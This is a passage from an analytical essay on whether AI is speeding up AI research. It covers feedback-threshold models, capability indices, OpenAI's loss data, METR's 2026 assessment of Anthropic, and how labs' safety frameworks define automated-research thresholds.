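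Those provisos are large, and the estimates depend on poor data. The two highest estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that experts disagree mainly because strong evidence is lacking. Even estimates of efficiency growth could change by close to a factor of ten if some common assumptions were relaxed, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Much of the past gain may also have come from better data, or from a few methods that help only in very large training runs. If so, some of the gains credited to research came from buying more chips, and such gains would stop when compute stopped growing.

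### How strong the feedback has to be

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so a test for today's labs has to include how much each improvement in AI helps. Cunningham and colleagues ask what happens to the rate of discovery when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Discovery changes directly, because some ideas have been used up and others have become possible. It also changes indirectly, because better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up research. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

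direct effect + (effect of capability on discovery × effect of efficiency on capability) > 1,

with each effect expressed as a percentage change per 1% change in its cause. The threshold is 1 because algorithms that are 1% better need 1% more improvement each year just to keep growing at the same percentage rate.

To put numbers in, they rearrange the condition as a product:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

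They set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They set the last term at 6.5, because multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 has typically added 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The condition then holds if one more point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

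Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no evidence for the middle term, and their estimate of it is rough. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. If AI gave researchers no benefit then and the fourfold benefit that Anthropic's staff reported by spring 2026, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9%. That is below 15%, even though the fourfold figure is probably too high.

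The true value may be even lower, because researchers' speed is only one input to research. With Greenblatt's exponent, a fourfold researcher speedup raises research effort 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point.

On the other hand, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If research effort had doubled over the last four points, each would have added about 19%, and the condition would already hold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing, and GovAI judges that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. One estimate they cite has algorithms improving tenfold a year rather than threefold. That would roughly double the returns to research and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would meet it but the 5% estimate would not.

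They also lack figures on algorithmic progress since 2024 and on how much labs spend running AI for their own research. The labs have much of this data and could publish it.

### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same balance with a number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. An outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. An improvement in AI's research ability amplifies itself if it leads to more than one equally large improvement later. The number is

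R = χ*a* / σ.

In this formula, *a* is how much improved AI would raise the productivity of later research if every useful result got through checking, training and deployment, and χ is the fraction that does. Burtsev uses σ for how quickly further progress gets harder, not for the elasticity of substitution. Gains amplify if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

Suppose *a* is 3 and σ is 2, but half of what the agents find is lost because nobody has time to check it. Then R is 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75. If the lab speeds up its checking so that 80% gets through, R rises to 1.2, and the lab crosses the threshold without a better AI model. In the basic version of Burtsev's model, adding compute or staff speeds up progress without changing R, because the lab uses up ideas faster as well as finding them faster. R would change only if the additions also removed a bottleneck such as slow checking.

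AI progress need not speed up dramatically after crossing the threshold. However fast the research goes, an extra gain can grow by a factor of at most R in each development cycle, which is the time it takes for an improvement to be put to use as a better research tool. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can grow by a factor of at most 1.44 a year.

Several labs can also cross the threshold together when none of them would alone. Suppose two labs each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and another 0.4 from the other's, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. An improvement that helps both then leads to 1.1 times as much improvement in each.

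Burtsev expects R to fall again as a line of research approaches its limits and σ rises, but the gains made in the meantime remain. In one simulation, R goes only slightly above 1 and soon drops back, but AI still reaches a chosen level of ability in about 13 years instead of 24. In another, R stays below 1 and AI reaches that level in about 21 years. These simulations are illustrations rather than forecasts, since Burtsev chose values that would produce different kinds of behaviour and acknowledges that no direct measurements determine *a*, how χ changes as AI improves, or how quickly research gets harder.

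Cunningham and colleagues therefore offer a test that someone could apply with a little more data, while Burtsev's formula is better for thinking about what a lab could change. We can't use either the test or the formula today to establish whether a lab is above the threshold.

### Why a speedup might fade

Agents may be much better at improving some parts of AI than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts. For example, if the code that runs on a lab's chips already reaches half of the chips' maximum speed, agents can make it at most twice as fast. Progress would surge until they reached that limit, then depend again on the parts they can't improve. A spurt is most likely in work that a computer can score, where agents have done best so far.

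The acceleration could last if agents learn to do the remaining tasks before the easy gains run out, a possibility Tadepalli models. Extra copies of an AI system can't make up for a task it is unable to do, just as no number of first-year students can replace one outstanding researcher. But if AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the lab has to spread the same chips over more work. So the acceleration lasts only if AI takes over the remaining tasks and increases its work per chip, both fast enough.

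Tadepalli calculates one return for taking over tasks and another for work per chip, each with a threshold of 1. Recent growth in the length of tasks AI can complete suggests a return of 3.45 for taking over tasks. For work per chip, the return is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out experiment compute, the bottleneck that worries sceptics most.

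Even if AI researchers are cheap and capable, there might be limits to how much they can do in parallel. A factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hires, because they have to make one change and see how it works before they can plan the next. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million agents are useful only if they don't all try the same thing. The standard models leave this out, since in them doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion.

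Trammell thinks better tools for coordinating agents raise the limits, and agents that share code and memories should be easier to coordinate than people. If those tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support steady growth, automation speeds up progress, but progress doesn't keep accelerating. Nobody has measured which of these cases is closest to the truth. One could give increasingly large teams of agents the same problem and deadline, and find the point at which extra agents stop helping.

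Training runs also cause delays, since they can take three months or more. GovAI points out that labs can shorten the wait by improving an existing model after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how much either would help.

### Why it might last

One argument for a lasting acceleration is that none of these bottlenecks has strong evidence behind it. Two of the economics paper's authors wrote in a note for METR that the evidence for any single bottleneck isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is a fair reply to anyone who is sure that the speedup will fade, but it is a weaker argument that the speedup will last, because one real bottleneck would be enough to make it fade.

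A better argument is that compute won't stay fixed. The strict test for self-sustaining acceleration holds it constant, but Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that alone raises research effort about 1.6-fold a year. AI's revenue also pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can make acceleration self-sustaining even when the software loop alone cannot. The economic loop is slower than the software loop, though, and depends on political consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

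Progress can also stay faster without accelerating forever. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates the effect of full automation when the software loop is too weak to sustain itself but compute keeps growing steadily. A lab that relies on people can expand its research staff only as fast as it can hire. Once AI does the research, the workforce grows with every new chip and every gain in efficiency. In the earlier example, a single boost to research effort gave the lab a six-month lead. A workforce that keeps growing faster than the human one did would give the lab a lead that grows every year.

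## What a rising rate of progress shows about automation

The forward calculation uses researchers' speedup to estimate how much faster AI should improve. One can also work backward, by measuring whether AI is improving faster than it used to and estimating how much help from AI would explain the change. This approach depends less on what laboratories reveal about their staff, because anyone can test a released model. But the measures of pace don't all agree, and progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to automation.

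### Capability indices and time horizons

No single benchmark can track AI for long, because within a few years models go from failing almost every question to answering almost all of them. A capability index puts many benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model that best fit the actual scores. The index can then compare two models that never took the same test, if other models' scores link those tests.

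Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Its paper *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and compared how well the curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI connects the change with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and which labs train with a lot of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were still weak in 2024, so they are unlikely to have caused the acceleration. The pace of AI progress can therefore almost double with very little automation.

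Index points have no natural unit, which makes a change of slope hard to interpret. When models get close to full marks on the benchmarks, the index needs harder ones, and the choice affects its scale. Developers also train their models with popular benchmarks in mind. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, suggests that an index might tend towards a straight line because benchmark makers and model developers keep reacting to each other.

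METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, time. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and finds the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. In the original trend, this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's updated estimates, it doubled about every 3.5 months across models released in 2024 and 2025, or grew roughly tenfold a year. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration in the same measure, 40% from October 2024. These estimates depend heavily on the start date chosen for the new trend, because each trend includes only a few models.

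Long tasks are also expensive to test. To test whether a model can do work that takes a person several weeks, someone has to design tasks of that length and find out how long people need for them. METR now also publishes its own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

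Tasks that are easy to score may also be a poor guide to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores, so conversion errors could explain part of the gap. The change over time is more relevant to the pace of progress, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If this continues, benchmarks will overstate how quickly AI is getting better at research.

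### OpenAI's loss data

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it hasn't seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss, would be 2.

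In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. By this fit, roughly three fifths of the total improvement since GPT-3.5 came in the nine months after the break.

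The ratio is large partly because the earlier slope is close to zero. If the loss had been falling by 0.039 a year instead of 0.022, the recent fall would be only four times as fast as the earlier one. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

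Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divided text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the newer models would look worse than they were. This would understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

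Even if the figures are right, loss misses much of what makes a model useful. The loss of OpenAI's models changed very little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though the models became far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

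In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. OpenAI's loss fell steeply, while neither ECI nor MCI showed a break in its trend at that time. In a note from 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use the tokens they write while working on a problem. Both indices let models write freely, so their scores depend on both abilities. If OpenAI's gains came mainly from better use of those tokens until 2025 and mainly from better prediction afterwards, an index could rise steadily throughout. The steep fall in loss would then reflect a change in the source of progress, not in its overall speed.

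Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been nearly flat. The two companies used different texts, so their loss levels aren't comparable.

OpenAI's flat years suggest an explanation for the acceleration that doesn't depend on AI speeding up research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, which arrived around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used computing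 power it previously couldn't use well. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, but doesn't claim to be certain that it happened. The explanation fits the date of the break well. If it is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

### Counting discoveries

One could count the discoveries that people and AI systems make instead of testing models. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (METR *Notes*, August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. Such records have an advantage over benchmarks because people want a new algorithm or a newly found software flaw for its own sake.

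But the number of discoveries also depends on how hard people look. Suppose mathematicians usually solve ten problems a year from a long list, and then a company runs its agents on the entire list and solves 50. The rate is five times higher, but many of the 50 may be problems that no expert had spent much time on. The next year's count could fall even if the agents were better. A count also treats a minor result the same as a major one unless somebody weights them, and experts would disagree about the weights. And solving math problems faster doesn't show that anyone is finding better ways to train models.

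The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, is closer to AI research. In another METR note, from April 2026, researchers classified the contributions to the contest as human or agent. This is more useful than a bare count because it gives evidence of who did the work as well as how fast the record is falling. But the contest involves a small model and published methods, while a lab's most valuable improvements are usually secret.

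### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough attempt to find out both how fast progress is and why. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

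METR described its access to information from Anthropic as "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The access included data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, and a forecast of a future model's performance. However, METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

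METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend would be about 15 points a year.

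The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of error. When METR tried other reasonable ways of analysing the scores, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores less reliable than Anthropic's.

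The unreleased internal models included in METR's analysis continued the faster trend. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but the internal models make that harder to argue. An earlier estimate, in the documentation for one of Anthropic's smaller models, was about 1.7.

A second piece of evidence is an indicator in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used it to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. The public version had described AI's effect on research as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

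METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So if the 80% estimate is right, AI contributed largely by helping people.

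*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's figures into a progress speedup of 1.7 from AI alone. Treating the contributions as multiplying together gives about the same answer, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Counting 80% of the extra progress instead gives 1.8. The difference hardly matters here, given how uncertain both the doubling and the 80% are.

Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's report, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public can inspect the index scores, which show that progress sped up, but most of the reasons for believing that AI caused the speedup are hidden.

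Some other facts affect how much to trust the result. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, while its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down. Anthropic could have reasons to want a high figure or a low one, and it's hard to say which would matter more.

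### What else can raise the pace

Steady growth in training compute produces only steady progress, so compute could explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before, which METR ruled out for Anthropic. A lab can still get a jump from an unusually large model. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the largest class of Claude model, followed by a steeper line. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos existed. Such a delay is reasonable because researchers need time to learn to use a better model, and their work has to go through training before it improves the next one. dprkay concludes that progress may well now be twice as fast as before, but was probably nearer 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

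Hiring could have the same effect as automation, since both add to research labour. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned it. One considered it the biggest factor in the acceleration, and the other put it among the two biggest. As with compute, hiring could explain a change in pace only if the staff were growing faster than before, and new employees take a while to become useful. Another researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it, so readers can't judge how plausible it is.

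New training methods are a more serious alternative, because they have already caused one acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* looks at each lab's best models separately and finds that the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models and overtook everyone else. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they began to improve about twice as fast. Each lab therefore seems to have had one speedup of about the same size, at different times. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later.

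This explanation also helps explain the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so for the industry as a whole it already includes most of OpenAI's faster progress, and this higher starting pace makes the later acceleration look smaller. OpenAI's history also shows that a faster trend can persist without capable agents, since its scores rose along a roughly straight line for some time after the break.

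METR accepts part of this, saying that other factors probably influenced late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then. METR saw Anthropic's records of reinforcement learning and pretraining, so it was in a much better position than outsiders to notice if one new method explained everything. That is a good reason to take its judgement seriously, but its judgement can't replace the evidence that Anthropic removed. On the public data alone, reinforcement learning explains the fast progress about as well as automation does.

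Tuning models to benchmarks can raise scores even if nothing else improves. METR limited its claim to well-specified tasks, and the best models are getting close to full marks on Anthropic's benchmarks. If a lab starts training harder on the kinds of tasks in an index, the index will speed up even if the models' usefulness for research doesn't. Smaller models can also catch up quickly by learning from the outputs of larger ones. dprkay found that when Mythos models were left out, the recent Opus models were improving by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos models. The Opus models can't keep improving faster for long without overtaking the Mythos models.

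In spring 2026, Todd considered two indirect signs, the revenue of AI companies and the price of compute. If better algorithms let a lab do more with each chip, the lab should be willing to pay more for chips. Prices did seem to be rising, but growing demand from customers would also raise them. Revenue seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

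### How automation can hide behind a steady pace

Neither a faster pace of progress nor a steady one shows whether AI is doing more of the research. Because ideas get harder to find, labs need about three times as much research effort each year as the year before to keep up the same pace. Suppose a lab's new staff and chips only double its effort one year. With both exponents in Jones's model set to 1, progress would fall to two thirds of its old rate. If AI raises effort by another factor of 1.5, the rate stays the same, even though a third of the lab's current progress depends on AI.

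For the same reason, the old pace may be the wrong comparison when progress does speed up. METR's figure compares Anthropic's progress with its earlier pace, not with the pace it would have had without AI. If progress without AI would have slowed to 0.8 times the old rate, doubling the old rate would mean that AI had raised the pace 2.5-fold. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration is a return to normal. METR lists this as one reason its estimate could be too high.

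### Working backwards from a doubling

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works out how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

The first step goes from overall progress to algorithms. Take the earlier example of effective compute that grows ninefold a year, half of it thanks to algorithms. At twice the pace, it grows by 9², or 81-fold. Training compute still supplies only its usual factor of three, so algorithms have to supply the other 27. Since 27 is 3³, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. In general,

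research speedup = 1 + (progress speedup − 1) / *s*,

where *s* is the share of the old progress that came from algorithms. If *s* is two thirds instead of a half, a doubling requires a research speedup of 2.5. Cotra accordingly puts it at about 2.5 to 3, then widens this to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step is to convert the speedup in algorithmic research into a speedup in labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so each has an exponent of 0.5 in the Cobb-Douglas formula. If experiment compute grows no faster than it would have anyway, the labour speedup has to be the square of the research speedup. A research speedup of 2 to 3 therefore requires a labour speedup of 4 to 9.

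The third step accounts for the easy ideas that the lab has used up by moving faster. This example uses the same version of Jones's model and the lower end of Cotra's range, where research goes twice as fast. If algorithms normally triple in efficiency each year, then after five months at double speed they are 3^(5/12), or 1.58, times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. Each further gain takes 1.58 times as much effort. To maintain double speed, the lab needs 2 × 1.58 = 3.16 times the effort, and squaring this gives a labour speedup of 10. Cotra also estimates "maybe" tenfold, without specifying this model.

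This is a speedup in the strongest sense, with every researcher doing everything, including thinking, ten times as fast. Cotra notes that the result fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who now say internal models speed them up about twelvefold. But Anthropic thought its staff's fourfold estimate in March was probably too high, so these reports only weakly support the result.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table repeats the first two steps for METR's central estimate, for the 1.4 it found across all developers, and for both ends of the range that would not surprise METR. The ranges in the table assume that algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of the old progress. The last three columns use different exponents for labour, including the 0.3 and 0.7 that Greenblatt found somewhat plausible.

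| Progress speedup | Research speedup needed | Labour speedup, exponent 0.7 | Labour speedup, exponent 0.5 | Labour speedup, exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45–1.6 | 1.7–2.0 | 2.1–2.6 | 3.5–4.8 |
| 1.4 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.0–2.3 | 2.6–3.2 | 4.8–7.1 |
| 2 | 2.5–3 | 3.7–4.8 | 6.3–9 | 21–39 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 7.2–10 | 16–25 | about 100–210 |

Even with Cotra's exponent of 0.5, the labour speedup needed ranges from about 2 to 25. Each step in working backwards magnifies errors. With five months of depletion, for example, starting from a research speedup of 2.5 instead of 2 would raise the labour speedup needed from 10 to about 25.

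Each row also holds only if AI caused the whole acceleration. If AI caused only half of a doubling, its progress speedup would be 1.5. With an exponent of 0.5, labour would then have to speed up by only 3 to 4 times, before allowing for used-up ideas.

Other estimates of the researcher speedup are well below tenfold. Kwa inferred about 2.5 from Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026. With Cotra's exponent, that would imply a progress speedup of 1.3 to 1.4, far short of a doubling. The fourfold estimate from the March poll would imply 1.5 to 1.7. Both estimates are older than METR's assessment, and the models have improved since, so researchers may have got much faster by October. If they didn't, AI can't account for most of a doubling under these assumptions. Anyone who finds a tenfold speedup implausible therefore has reason to suspect that new methods or tuning to benchmarks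 caused part of the doubling, or that extra labour contributes more to progress than an exponent of 0.5 implies.

The acceleration matters even if AI contributed little to it. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that if progress has sped up for some reason other than extra labour from AI, the same research effort must be producing more progress than before. That would make a self-sustaining acceleration more likely, because each addition to research effort would produce more progress. The argument is weaker if a single new method caused the speed-up. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, for example, may have made several years of progress easier, but a lab can introduce it only once.

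If AI labour caused the doubling, the doubling is evidence against the strictest view of compute as a bottleneck, which holds that more labour hardly helps. Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck at higher speeds. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

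A lab could measure how much its algorithms have improved by training small models with its methods from different dates. Using the same compute for each model would remove the effect of larger training runs, and scoring the models on tasks the lab's developers had never seen would remove most of the effect of tuning to benchmarks. Some improvements help only at large scale, so the lab would need to repeat the comparison at several model sizes.

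The lab could then trace each large improvement to its source by recording when someone first proposed each change that went into a new model, who or what developed it, and how many experiments it took. If most of OpenAI's gains in 2026 came from ideas that its staff had already worked out in 2024, gw's explanation would be right. If agents had found the ideas behind those gains or cut months from their development, automation would be the better explanation. These records would be far better evidence of the cause than the date on which the loss began to fall.

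Comparing labs would help test nostalgebraist's explanation. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, each lab should speed up soon after adopting it on a large scale, regardless of how much its researchers use agents. If automation caused it, labs that adopted reinforcement learning long before should speed up again as their agents improve. OpenAI is the obvious lab to watch because its reasoning speedup came in 2024. ECI showed no new break when OpenAI's loss began to fall in 2026, which is some evidence against automation, but this is only one lab and the index may be slow to show a change.

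Over time, the shape of the trend should also help distinguish automation from a one-off improvement in methods. A one-off improvement would change the slope once, after which the line would stay straight or gradually return to the old pace. Automation should make the line keep getting steeper as better models speed up researchers more, unless limited compute or harder problems slow progress. With intervals as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, it will take more than a few new models to tell the two patterns apart.

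An experiment could settle the matter sooner. A lab could give some of its research teams the newest internal model at once and make others, chosen at random, wait three months. It would then compare how much the two groups improved the lab's algorithms for a given amount of experiment compute. This would measure the benefit of the newest model over the previous one, and repeating the experiment with later models would show whether that benefit was growing. The two groups would have to avoid sharing code and ideas, or the teams that waited would benefit from the new model anyway. The lab would also have to accept slower progress from some of its best researchers, which would be hard for a company racing its competitors.

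## How thresholds for automated AI research are defined and checked

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises extra safety measures once AI doubles the pace at which the company's models improve. Someone has to decide whether that has happened, even though estimates of the pace vary widely and people dispute its cause. Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and the current version took effect on 8 July 2026.

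### Anthropic's two tests

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can reach its threshold for automated research in two ways. The company reaches it if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if its models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline rate.

A doubling meets the pace test only if automation, as opposed to more staff or chips, plausibly explains a substantial part of it. The trend must also look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic may count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

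The policy distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling progress requires speeding up labour at least sixfold.

The hardest part of checking a threshold is choosing the baseline. Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest progress it sustained before AI helped much. METR's estimate of a doubling uses a simpler baseline, the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Whether the same data meet a threshold can depend on which baseline is used. METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.7, but the factor could be above 2 if progress would have slowed down without AI.

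The threshold also depends on Anthropic's fastest earlier pace. If Anthropic once sustained 1.2 times its average pace without much help from AI, it would now need 2.4 times the average to cross the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it. That conclusion is reasonable if METR's average is close to the policy's baseline, but the public evidence isn't enough to show that it is.

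### Ability, pace and share

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines two levels for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Reaching "Critical" requires either a superhuman research agent or a sustained speedup in which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024.

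A fivefold pace requires a much larger labour speedup than a doubling does. With the formulas Cotra used, it would take a speedup of about 50 to 80 times if algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of the old progress. A company that waited for a fivefold pace would already be far past Anthropic's threshold.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, also sets thresholds for both pace and ability. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers who improve AI, at roughly the same total cost. The framework gives no number for "substantially", which avoids disputes over results just below a cutoff but leaves outsiders unable to tell when the company should have acted.

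OpenAI set itself the goal of developing an AI research intern, and says it reached that goal in September 2026 with a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. A system can meet the definition of a research intern without speeding up progress or replacing any researcher.

None of these definitions uses AI's share of the work, although Anthropic publishes a figure for it. AI leads 26% of the research work and at least collaborates on more than 90% of it, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its published automation figures would trigger limits.

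| Definition | What it measures | How a lab could meet it without the others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's replacement test; Google DeepMind's automation level | Ability, at a given cost | AI could do the researchers' jobs, but a shortage of chips keeps progress slow |
| Anthropic's pace test; Google DeepMind's acceleration level | Pace, with AI as a cause | Agents multiply what people achieve, but can't work without them |
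| OpenAI's "High" level | Usefulness to researchers | Every researcher gets more done, but experiments wait for chips |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level | Ability, or a fivefold pace | A superhuman agent exists, but the lab has barely used it |
| OpenAI's research intern | Ability, under direction | Agents finish tasks that people define for them |
| Anthropic's AI-led share | Share of the work | Agents lead the routine work, but people's decisions limit progress |

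A policy with only a replacement test would therefore miss a lab that was progressing three times as fast while its people still made every important decision. If a lab had a model that could replace its whole staff but had not yet started using it, a pace test alone would not detect this.

### Checking whether a model could replace researchers

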